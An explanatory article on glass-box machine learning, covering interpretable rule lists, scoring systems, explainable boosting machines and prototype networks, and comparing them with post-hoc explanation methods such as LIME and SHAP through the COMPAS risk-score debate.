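# Glass-box AI: readable models, open training data and the case for them over opaque systems

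## What is a glass-box model?

Glass-box AI is machine learning in which developers build a model so that a person can follow how it turns inputs into an output. Its opposite is black-box AI, where people can see the inputs and outputs but little of what happens in between. The difference matters most when a prediction can change somebody's life. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool is a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of facts, fitted to old child-welfare records. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) classes it as glass-box because auditors can inspect the weights and see which facts raise a family's score. The paper contrasts it with a résumé screener that Amazon built and then scrapped, which marked down applications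 that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports. Nobody could point to the rule responsible, because the bias came from many weak signals inside an opaque model.

### Predictions, log odds and AUC

A model is a formula or procedure that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction. Each fact, such as a person's age or number of earlier arrests, is called a feature. In machine learning, a computer program searches for a formula that fits the training data, which is a collection of past cases with known outcomes.

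Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a model small enough to show almost whole. It estimates the chance that police will arrest a released prisoner again within three years. A person gets one point for two or more prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. Two further items about past arrests add a point each. A table turns the total into a risk:

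| Total points | Chance of arrest within three years |
|---|---|
| 4 | 95.3% |
| 3 | 88.1% |
| 2 | 73.1% |
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 26.9% |
| −1 | 11.9% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, to whom neither further item applies, scores 2 and so has a predicted risk of 73.1%.

Each point adds exactly 1 to the log odds of arrest, whoever receives it. The odds are the chance of arrest divided by the chance of no arrest, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. At a score of 2, the odds are 73.1 over 26.9, or about 2.72, so the log odds are 1. The log odds are 0 at a score of 1, where the odds are even, and 2 at a score of 3. In percentage terms, a point raises the chance of arrest by 23 percentage points in the middle of the table but only 7 at the top. Many glass-box models add up contributions on the log-odds scale.

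Researchers often use the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person whom police arrested again has a higher score than a randomly chosen person whom they did not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures only ranking, so a model with a high AUC can still overstate everyone's risk.

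### Two kinds of black box

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand, as a deep neural network is, or if its owner keeps it secret. The score card above would become a black box if its owner stopped publishing it, even with the same contents.

Rudin's real-world example is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors, and the company behind it does not publish the formula. Experts designed it from surveys, without a standard learning algorithm, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would count as interpretable if it were public. Outsiders cannot fully check that inference because the formula is secret. The secrecy also causes practical problems. The score does not include the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are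 supposed to consider separately. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, whereas a printed score card would let them see the omission.

Secrecy and complexity need different remedies, because disclosing a model does not make it simpler. Outsiders at least know the variables and general form of an open model, even a complicated one, whereas they may not even be able to run test cases through a secret model, however simple it is. Secrecy can also encourage complexity. A company whose business depends on a secret formula has a reason to make it longer, because a rival can easily reverse-engineer a short one.

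### Three ways to understand a model

A glass-box model is one whose own structure lets a person follow how inputs become an output. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, adds that such a model is easy to describe accurately and to alter. A post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact, does not turn a black box into a glass one. Beyond this, definitions are looser. Rudin thinks no all-purpose definition is possible, but that interpretable models usually have a form constrained to make them useful to somebody or consistent with something already known about the field (for example, that risk should never fall as a certain variable rises). Rystrøm and colleagues reserve "glass-box" for logic that a program has learned from data and put hand-written rules in a separate class. They require only that experts be able to inspect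 the logic, so a family in Allegheny County may be no better able to follow its score than before.

"Follow" also covers several abilities, which Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the prediction. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough to narrow the room for disagreement.

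A model is decomposable if each input, number and step has a plain meaning, as when one branch of a tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. This rules out models built on anonymous or heavily processed features, however short they are. Readers can also read too much into the parts of a decomposable model. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or weak immunity. The weight is legible in either case, but a reader who took it for the effect of the vaccine would be wrong in at least one.

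Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a single solution, even on new data. They had no such guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these distinctions to sort its candidate models, and it caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. How the three relate is less settled. A widely used survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats them as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That claim seems too strong, as a short rule list shows.

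### A rule list, a large tree and an open neural network

Rudin prints a rule list that the CORELS algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. Anyone can apply this list in seconds, and a five-line list would be hardly more work. Readers can see each condition and object to it, including the one that counts being male against a young defendant. CORELS also provides a proof that no other rule list scores better on its chosen trade-off between errors and number of rules. Older methods add conditions one at a time and offer no such proof. If one of them produced the same list, a person could simulate it just as easily but would know much less about why training ended there, so the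 survey's nesting would fail.

A decision tree with 2,000 leaves is harder to classify, because whether it is a glass box depends on what someone wants to know about it. The tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and each leaf is an end point with its own prediction. A tree this size contains 1,999 questions, but if it is evenly balanced, no single case needs more than eleven. Lipton noticed this gap and suggested splitting simulatability into two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work behind one prediction. An applicant who wants to know why a bank refused a loan can read eleven answers and have the exact reason. Someone who wants to know how the tree treats young applicants in general needs software to query it, because the whole tree is too large to hold in mind. Rystrøm and colleagues likewise warn that a highly branched tree can exceed human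 limits while remaining inspectable in theory.

The neural network with published weights more clearly fails to qualify as a glass box, because it is still too complex for a person to follow. Anyone can download the weights, and the arithmetic is elementary, but a mid-sized language model performs about eight billion multiplications to produce one fragment of text. A person doing one per second would need about 250 years. Examining the parts does not help much either. IBM's *What is black box AI?* counts even open-source models as black boxes because their developers may not know what it means when a given combination of neurons activates, even though they know broadly how data moves through the layers.

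Whether a model counts as a glass box depends more on its size than on its type. Lipton points out that a deep enough decision tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Other uses of the term

In software engineering, white-box testers read the source code and design tests from it, while black-box testers use only the program's inputs and outputs. A program can go through white-box testing and still contain a model that nobody understands.

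"Glass box" can also refer to access. An article in Scientific American recommends putting software "in a glass box" so that testers and well-meaning hackers can find its weaknesses. A looser usage covers what a company tells people about its AI. Tarafdar, Rets and colleagues (2025), in *How HireVue Created "Glass Box" Transparency for its AI Application*, describe five types of transparency practice at HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews. They advise AI companies to look beyond the workings of the algorithm to the development process, the interface, clients' needs and regulation. Under this looser usage, a company could describe its AI as a glass box even if the model itself remained opaque.

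A third usage applies the term to transparent checks around an opaque system. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) translates a value such as privacy into explicit rules about a system's inputs and outputs, then checks that they follow those rules. The system itself can be a deep network. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) goes further and uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by stated probabilities, to do the reasoning. A language model reads the documents beforehand and writes the answer afterwards. Only the Bayesian network is a glass-box model in the sense defined above, and Leonelli treats translating between the language model's text and the diagram's variables as an unsolved problem.

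### From teaching machines to Microsoft

The phrase "glass box" was in use in computing by 1981, when du Boulay, O'Shea and Monk used it in *The black box inside the glass box*, a paper on teaching beginners to program. They wanted beginners to picture an idealised computer with few parts (simplicity) and to be able to watch selected parts of it at work (visibility).

Medical expert systems were facing a related problem. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, ran on hand-written rules and could list the ones behind a given diagnosis. Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that they wanted this ability because experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) wanted the reasoning to seem logical to users at any level of expertise, which meant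 fitting the explanation to the user, and this proved difficult. When researchers built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on top of MYCIN's rules, they were surprised by how little its explanations helped students, who could read the rules but lacked the understanding that had gone into writing them.

Learned models later displaced hand-written rules in much of AI, and the problem returned, harder than before. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) listed questions that a user should be able to answer, including when the system fails and how to correct an error. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha set the goal of systems that users can understand and "appropriately" trust. The word "appropriately" marks a change from MYCIN's day because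 it allows that the right response to an explanation may be to trust the system less.

In 2019 Microsoft researchers gave the term a concrete meaning for programmers by releasing *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), a free software package that separates "glassbox" models from "blackbox" explainers, the tools for explaining existing systems. The OECD's catalogue entry for *InterpretML* lists linear and logistic regression, decision trees, rule lists and Microsoft's own explainable boosting machine as glassbox. The label depends on the type of model, so even a decision tree with 2,000 leaves counts as glassbox.

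### The four claims

TechTarget's *Solving the AI black box problem through transparency*, a trade feature, plainly states the case for glass-box AI. All three people it quotes work for companies that sell AI (Fractal Analytics, Nara Logics and SparkBeyond), which is a reason to treat their claims with care but not to dismiss them. The SparkBeyond speaker says most people can take in a rule with five or six factors, which is consistent with the limit of about seven items that Rudin takes from psychology.

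Advocates claim that people can read a glass-box model, and TechTarget even calls an explanation "guaranteed". They also claim that analysts can explain, examine and change the training data. A readable model does not ensure this, since a score card can fit on a postcard while the records behind it sit in a closed database. From these two claims, advocates conclude that people can rely on the system when its decisions carry ethical weight. Finally, they claim that glass-box models are at most only slightly less accurate than opaque ones. Researchers make the stronger versions of this claim. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule, and Nori and colleagues report that their boosting machine can match many black-box models.

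TechTarget's own promise about accuracy is that a white-box system "has gone through rigorous testing". That idea may come from the feature's diagram, which compares white-box and black-box testing. But a model can be readable without having been tested. Florida, Texas and California ran public-benefits systems on rules that people had written in code, with no learned model. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, the failures typically came from rules that programmers had coded wrongly or that distorted the policy, although caseworkers often reviewed sample outputs before they became final.

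## How does a glass-box model reach a decision?

Readers follow the main types of glass-box model in different ways. With a rule list or a small tree, they check conditions. With a scoring system, they add up a few whole numbers. With an additive model, they read values off curves and add them up. With a prototype network, which classifies images, they compare pictures.

### Rule lists

Here again is the rule list that Rudin prints for Broward County, with its lines numbered:

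1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The reader starts at the top and stops at the first line that fits. A 22-year-old man with three prior offences is too old for line 1 but fits line 2, so the list predicts arrest. A 40-year-old woman with three prior offences fits neither of the first two lines. Line 3 requires more than three offences, so it does not apply either, and the list predicts no arrest. The list would predict arrest for her if she had one more prior offence, and no arrest for him if he were 24.

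The rules look like something an experienced clerk might have written, but CORELS (short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned them from data. It searches for the list with the lowest value of

R = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, each rule adds as much to R as misclassifying 1% of the training cases, so an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. A three-rule list that misclassifies 33% of cases would have an R of 0.36. A four-rule list that misclassifies 32.5% would have an R of 0.365, so CORELS would choose the shorter list even though it makes more mistakes.

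CORELS also decides what each rule predicts by majority vote among the training cases that reach it. A rule whose cases split 51 to 49 therefore gives the same unqualified "arrest" as one whose cases split 90 to 10. The formula gives false alarms and missed arrests equal weight. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), who present CORELS in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, accept that their lists are not causal and do not account for how harmful each kind of error is, and conclude that nobody should use them to make policy.

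### How CORELS avoids trying every list

For the Florida data, CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, such as "18 to 20 and male". The order of the rules matters, so there are about 1.8 million possible three-rule lists and 25 billion five-rule lists. CORELS uses a technique called branch and bound, which builds lists one rule at a time and discards a partial list as soon as it can prove that no way of extending it will produce the best list.

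The proof relies on the fact that no later rule can correct an early rule's mistake, because a person misclassified by an early rule never reaches the later rules. Each added rule also increases the penalty. So for every list with the same opening rules, R is at least the error from those rules plus the penalty for them. Suppose that λ is 0.005 and the best list so far has an R of 0.350. If a two-rule opening already misclassifies 34.5% of all cases, every list that starts with it has an R of at least 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355. CORELS can drop that opening, along with the millions of longer lists that start with it.

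Several further facts shrink the search:

- A rule must classify at least a share λ of the training cases correctly, or the list would do better without it. With 6,217 people in the training data and λ at 0.005, that is about 31 people.
- Where two openings contain the same conditions in a different order, CORELS keeps only the better one.
- Some people in the data have identical features but different outcomes. If 40 out of 100 such people faced a new charge and 60 did not, every possible list gets at least 40 of them wrong, which raises the floor.

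The last of these shortcuts mattered most for the Florida data. With all its shortcuts on, CORELS usually found the best list in about a second and took about a minute to prove that no list was better, after some 26 million checks. When Angelino and colleagues switched off the shortcut for identical people, the program ran out of memory after more than two hours.

The proof shows only that the rule list is optimal on the training data, among lists built from conditions the researchers chose, including the age bands. They replaced ProPublica's single band for people under 25 with narrower ones. Otherwise, CORELS could not have produced a rule about 18-to-20-year-olds.

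The best list also depends somewhat on the sample. Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. In seven runs, the second rule covered people aged 21 to 22 with two or three prior offences. In the other three, an additional rule covered people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. Seven of the lists would therefore predict "no arrest" for a 24-year-old with three prior offences, and three would predict "arrest". That person could see the reason for the prediction in any one list, but not that a slightly different sample could have reversed it.

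### The comparison with COMPAS

Northpointe, now Equivant, sells COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), the secret formula described earlier. It uses 130-odd factors to produce a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A sample questionnaire asks how often the person has barely enough money to get by, whether it is easy to get drugs in the neighbourhood, and whether either parent ever went to jail.

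Broward County uses COMPAS before trial. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the scores and later records of people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. Angelino and colleagues used 6,907 of these records to compare CORELS with COMPAS, counting any COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would face a new charge within two years. Over ten tests on people left out of the training data, CORELS was right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a gap well within the variation between tests. Neither figure is impressive, since always predicting "no" would have been right 54% of the time.

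COMPAS and CORELS also made similar mistakes. Both gave false alarms more often for black defendants than for white ones, and more often missed white defendants who went on to face new charges. ProPublica had pointed to this pattern as evidence that COMPAS was racially biased. CORELS reproduced it using only age, sex and criminal history, and when the researchers offered it race as a feature, no optimal list used it. They suggest that the pattern comes from the records, because black defendants in the data tended to be younger and averaged 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

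Two models can make similar errors for different reasons, so this does not show that COMPAS works the same way. It also does not make the rule list fair, and Angelino and colleagues do not claim that it is. But critics can test how much a disputed rule adds to the list's accuracy. When the researchers let CORELS use only age and prior offences, it found the same two rules in all ten runs. They predict arrest for anyone with more than three priors, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. The list's accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS, so a court could have dropped the rule about young men with little or no loss of accuracy.

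Length also creates errors. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain at least one mistake. (For 130 independent entries, the figure is 73%.) In *Optimized Scoring Systems*, Rudin and Ustun describe how Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record, was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score and had little means of finding out how it was calculated. Officials have also miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment, even though it is fully published and has only nine factors, and a lawsuit followed.

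### Optimal trees

A rule list is a decision tree in which each "no" leads to the next question and each "yes" ends the process. In a general tree, either answer can lead to another question, so there are many more possible trees at any given depth, and searching through them is harder.

Older programs such as CART and C4.5 build trees greedily, adding one question at a time without reconsidering earlier ones. Rudin warns that they may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees (GOSDT) applies the CORELS approach to trees and uses bounds to prove that its result is optimal. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that GOSDT produces smaller trees than greedy methods, with competitive accuracy. GOSDT works on yes-or-no features, so someone must first turn a quantity such as income into questions such as "above £30,000?".

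The search also takes longer, an effect termed an "interpretability tax" in the same benchmark. Search time rises steeply when developers lower λ to permit more detail. On New York police records of stops and searches, CORELS took 0.6 seconds with λ at 0.04 and found a two-rule list. With λ at 0.0025, it took about 27 minutes and found lists of six to ten rules.

### Scoring systems

A rule list gives the same answer to a borderline case and an obvious one, but a scoring system can give a probability instead. Scoring systems are much older than machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published one for parole that added points if a prisoner was a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. Doctors still use many scoring systems that experts wrote by hand, such as CHADS2, which converts five facts about a heart patient into a risk of stroke between 1.9% and 18.2%.

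The re-arrest score card described earlier came from a program called RiskSLIM. These are its five items in full:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Any prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or older at release | −1 |

One formula generates all the percentages in the card's risk table:

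risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

The formula is another way of writing the log-odds rule, with the log odds of arrest equal to the score minus 1. Each point therefore multiplies the odds of arrest by e, which is about 2.718. The formula subtracts the same 1 for everybody, so the designers could leave it off the card and build it into the risk table.

A person who leaves prison at 22 with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, scores 2, and the formula gives a risk of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73.1%. If one of the three arrests was for breaking a local ordinance, the score is 3 and the risk is 88.1%. If the same person had left prison at 25 with no ordinance arrest, the score would be 1 and the risk 50%. The risk changes in large jumps because the card is simple enough to use without a calculator. A person's actual risk doesn't fall by 23 percentage points when they turn 25,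 and the card also gives the same number of points for any total from two to four arrests.

### How RiskSLIM chooses the points

RiskSLIM can give each feature any whole number of points from −10 to 10. Most features get zero and don't appear on the card. It chooses the points that minimise the average logistic loss plus λ times the number of features that remain. The logistic loss of a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A prediction of 73.1% has a loss of 0.31 if police arrest the person again and 1.31 if they do not. Confident mistakes add the most loss, so minimising it favours percentages that match real frequencies, a property statisticians call calibration.

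Ustun and Rudin (2016) argue in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* that the shortcut of fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding its weights can damage both accuracy and calibration in ways that are hard to repair. For example, three weights of 0.4 all round to zero, although together they would have more than tripled the odds for somebody with all three features. Trial and error is also slow. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand before turning to RiskSLIM.

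Trying every card is impossible, since even ten features allow about 17 trillion combinations of points. RiskSLIM instead replaces the curved loss function with flat surfaces that touch it from below. The minimum of these surfaces is easy to compute, and no card can have a lower loss. Each time the search reaches a promising set of whole-number points, RiskSLIM adds a surface that touches the true loss there, which raises this lower bound. The search ends when the bound reaches the loss of the best card found so far. Fitting the re-arrest card to 22,530 records took 20 minutes. On held-out records, the card's predicted risks differed from the observed ones by 1.7 percentage points on average, and its AUC was 0.697.

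The proof of optimality also helps developers find out why a score card performs poorly. They often have to meet practical requirements, such as a limit of ten features or a rule that risk must exceed 90% for a certain group. If a provably optimal card performs poorly, the requirements are too strict for that kind of model and that data. With a hand-rounded card, developers can't tell whether the requirements or the method is at fault.

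For users who need a yes or no, Rudin and Ustun offer a related program, SLIM, which picks points for a single cut-off. Its re-arrest card gives two points for being 18 to 24 at release and predicts arrest for any total above 1, so it flags the 22-year-old. Every step of the decision is visible, but the card still makes many mistakes. In testing, it flagged 76.6% of the people police arrested again and 44.5% of those they did not.

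### Additive models and the explainable boosting machine

On the RiskSLIM card, age contributes +1 up to 24, nothing from 25 to 39, and −1 from 40. Drawn as a graph, this is a staircase with three steps. An additive model keeps the idea of adding up one contribution per feature but lets each contribution follow almost any curve. Its general form, including terms for pairs of features, is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

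E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of "yes". The link function g converts it to the scale on which the model adds its terms, usually log odds. β₀ is a baseline that applies to everybody. Each fⱼ is a shape function, a curve showing how much each value of feature j raises or lowers the prediction. The last sum covers pairs of features whose joint effect differs from their separate effects added together.

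Hastie and Tibshirani introduced these models in the 1980s, with smooth curves. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns its curves in a different way, by boosting, which means adding up many small corrections. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, describe the procedure, which for a model of loan defaults would run roughly as follows:

1. Start with flat curves, so that every applicant has the same predicted risk.
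2. For each past loan, calculate the residual, which is the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) minus the predicted risk. If the prediction was 20%, a default leaves a residual of 0.8 and a repayment leaves −0.2.
3. Take one feature, such as debt, and fit a very small decision tree to the residuals using that feature alone. The tree might find that the predictions are too low for people whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income.
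4. Add a small fraction of that correction to the debt curve, perhaps a hundredth, and recalculate the residuals.
5. Do the same for the next feature, and continue in rotation, for as many as ten thousand rounds.

Ordinary boosting programs such as XGBoost also add up thousands of small trees, but each tree can mix several features, so nobody can separate the effect of one feature from the rest. In an EBM, every tree in the main rotation uses a single feature. The trees for debt therefore add up to a single curve, which the program stores as a table of values, and it can then discard the trees. An EBM usually averages the curves from several training runs on random samples of the data, which still leaves one curve for each feature.

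The tiny steps also matter when features overlap. If income and savings rise together, a program that made large corrections would attribute the effect of both to whichever feature it used first. When the program makes small corrections, using each feature in turn, it divides the effect between them, and Nori and colleagues report that the order of the features then makes no difference.

Finally, the program looks for pairs of features that improve the predictions and trains a term for each pair in a similar way. A term for one feature can be drawn as a curve on an ordinary graph, but a term for two needs a heat map, a grid in which colour shows the contribution of each combination of values. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) argues that two-feature terms remain interpretable because people can still see them, though a heat map is clearly harder to read than a curve.

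### A loan decision

The table below shows how an EBM might assess one loan application. All the numbers are invented.

| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution to log odds of default |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | −2.0 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 45% | +0.7 |
| Late payments in the past year | 2 | +0.9 |
| Years in current job | 8 | −0.4 |
| Debt payments and late payments together | 45% and 2 | +0.2 |
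| **Total** | | **−0.6** |

The risk of default is 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or 35%. A bank that refuses applicants above 30% would turn this one down, and the table gives the complete reason. The late payments raised the risk the most, and the steady job lowered it.

The applicant might ask what would have happened without the late payments. The +0.9 has to be replaced, not just removed, because zero late payments also has a value on the curve. If that value is −0.3 and the pair term falls to 0, the total is −2.0, the risk is 12%, and the bank approves the loan. Anyone with the stored tables can work this out exactly. But the answer describes only the model, and does not show that paying on time would lower this person's real chance of default by 23 percentage points.

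### Prototype networks for images

None of these methods suits photographs, where a single feature is the colour of one pixel. In *This Looks Like That* (2018), Chen, Li and colleagues built a neural network called ProtoPNet that classifies an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. Its early layers convert the picture into a grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers. During training, the network learns a set of prototypes for each class, in the same numerical form, and matches each prototype to the most similar patch in the training images so that people can see it. For a new picture, the network measures the distance between every prototype and every patch, converts small distances into high similarity scores, and adds up the weighted scores for each class. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives an example from a set of 200 bird species. The network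 labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head resembles that in one training photograph and its wing bars resemble those in another.

The final sum is as easy to follow as a score card, and it is the model's actual calculation. The readable part ends at the similarity scores, which are computed from lists of numbers produced by ordinary, opaque network layers. A viewer can see that the network matched two patches but cannot tell whether it matched them by colour, shape or texture. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, address this by showing several training patches for each prototype, so that a viewer may notice, for instance, that all of them are the same shade of blue. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate method that explains the prototypes after training, which brings back post-hoc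 explanation in a model whose main attraction was not needing it.

### When a readable form stops being readable

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBMs as "completely interpretable", which is fair for a single curve or a prediction with a handful of terms, but not for a large model. A model with 30 features has 30 curves and 435 possible pairs, more than anyone can hold in mind. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* therefore classes EBMs as decomposable and small trees as simulatable. To deal with this problem, Schwartz and colleagues cut their credit model's features by 88.5%, to ten. They chose the ten by training an opaque model on all the features and ranking them by their influence on it, so the finished model is readable, but the reasons for choosing those features are less clear.

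Long rule lists are hard to understand, even when each rule is plainly worded. The fortieth rule applies only to people who matched none of the first 39, so a reader cannot understand it without reading those too.

Correlated features make even short models hard to interpret. Suppose two features always have the same value. A developer could add any amount to one curve and subtract it from the other without changing any prediction, so the data cannot determine which pair of curves is right. Real features rarely match exactly, but the more closely they do, the less each curve means on its own. An EBM's rotation through the features tends to split the effect between them, which can make two features look mildly important when they jointly record one important fact. *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* (Shree Charran R, 2023) lists two related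 faults in EBMs: pair terms that reflect only redundant features, and one feature that dominates all the pairs.

A hand-scored form can be just as puzzling. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, reproduced in Rudin's lecture slides *Scoring Systems*, takes two points off an offender's score if the victim died and adds two if the victim had slight injuries or none. This is probably because killers in the original sample went on to commit less violence than other offenders, perhaps due to their age or circumstances. The arithmetic is trivial, but someone who took the item as a judgement about the crime, or as a cause of future violence, would misread it.

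An input can be opaque even when the sum is clear. The heaviest item on the same form, worth between −3 and +12 points, is the result of a separate test, the Psychopathy Checklist. To understand why an offender got 12 points, a reader would have to examine that test and the person who administered it. The anonymous features mentioned earlier are the extreme case. An EBM fitted to them would still produce exact curves, but nobody could name the quantities plotted.

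## Is it enough to explain an opaque model afterwards?

Developers can keep a black-box model and add a post-hoc explanation. This is often easier than building a glass-box model, because many explanation methods only require running the black box on chosen inputs and recording the outputs. It also lets a company keep its formula secret. Rudin thinks explaining a black box afterwards is the wrong approach for decisions that seriously affect people's lives.

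### LIME and SHAP

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to a black box's outputs on similar cases. Suppose a black box rejects a loan application. LIME generates many variations on the application, some with slightly less debt, some with an extra late payment, and runs them through the black box. It then fits a short weighted sum to the results, counting the variations most like the real application most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. A large positive weight on debt means that, for applications like this one, more debt raises the predicted risk.

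SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides credit for a prediction among the model's features, using a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings. Suppose the predicted risk of default is 10% for an average applicant, 20% when the model is given this applicant's late payments, 15% when it is given only the debt, and 40% when it is given both. Late payments add 10 points if included first and 25 if included second, so their share is the average, 17.5. Debt's share, calculated the same way, is 12.5. The two shares add up to 30, the difference between this applicant's predicted risk and the average applicant's. With 30 features there are more than a billion combinations, so SHAP programs usually estimate the shares from a sample.

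LIME and SHAP can give different explanations of the same case even when both work as intended. If an opaque model predicts a 40% risk for anyone with two or more late payments and 10% for everyone else, an applicant with six gets 40%. If LIME tries only variations with between four and eight late payments, the prediction never changes, so late payments get a weight of zero. If SHAP compares the applicant with people who have never paid late, it attributes the whole 30-point difference to late payments. LIME's answer is useful for judging whether one fewer late payment would have helped, and SHAP's for seeing how this applicant differs from the rest. A bank that sends out either explanation without saying which question it answers will mislead some customers.

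SHAP's explanation also depends on the comparison group. If the bank compares the same applicant with people who all have at least two late payments, SHAP attributes none of the result to late payments.

Both methods change some features while leaving others alone, so they can also test the black box on people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years in the same job. The training data contains no such cases, so the black box's predictions for them may mean little. A dishonest owner could also build a model that detects artificial cases and behaves well only on those.

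### The fidelity argument

Rudin's main objection applies to any method of this kind, however well somebody designs it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box does.
2. If it reproduced everything, nobody would need the black box, because they could use the explanation in its place.
3. So an explanation that accompanies a black box must be wrong about some cases.
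4. Users cannot know for certain whether it is wrong about the case in front of them.
5. They therefore cannot trust the explanation, or the black box that it is meant to justify.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, and so misdescribes it in one case out of ten. Those errors may be concentrated in the cases where an explanation matters most. Suppose that, out of every 100 applications, the explanation agrees with the model on all 80 easy ones but only 10 of the 20 borderline ones. Overall agreement is still 90%, but the explanation is wrong for half of the people with the most reason to contest a decision.

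Agreement also doesn't show that the explanation is right about the other 90%, because two models can reach the same prediction from different features. Rudin thinks ProPublica's well-known accusation against COMPAS, the secret risk score, went wrong in this way. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race still made a difference after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin, following criticism from criminologists, replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear, and that it may well not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

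A small invented example shows how this can happen. A secret formula gives 8 points to anyone under 25 and 2 points to everyone else, and ignores race. An investigator has four scores to work with and fits a linear model to them. The best fit is 11 points, minus 0.3 for each year of age, plus 3 for members of group A:

| Person | Age | Secret score | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 8 | 11 − 6 + 3 = 8 |
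| Group A | 40 | 2 | 11 − 12 + 3 = 2 |
| Group B | 30 | 2 | 11 − 9 = 2 |
| Group B | 30 | 2 | 11 − 9 = 2 |

The linear model matches every score but is wrong about race. It cannot represent a sudden drop at 25, so it uses race to make up the difference. The investigator would discover the mistake from a 30-year-old in group A, who gets 5 points from the linear model but 2 from the secret formula.

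Rudin's criticism applies to only part of ProPublica's case. ProPublica found that COMPAS gave false alarms more often for black defendants by comparing scores with what people went on to do, so that finding does not depend on the linear model. Rudin also cannot show that COMPAS ignores race, because the formula is secret. But the dispute does show that a model fitted to a black box's outputs is weak evidence of how the black box produces them. Rudin would prefer people to call such models "summaries of predictions" and keep the word "explanation" for accounts of what the black box computes.

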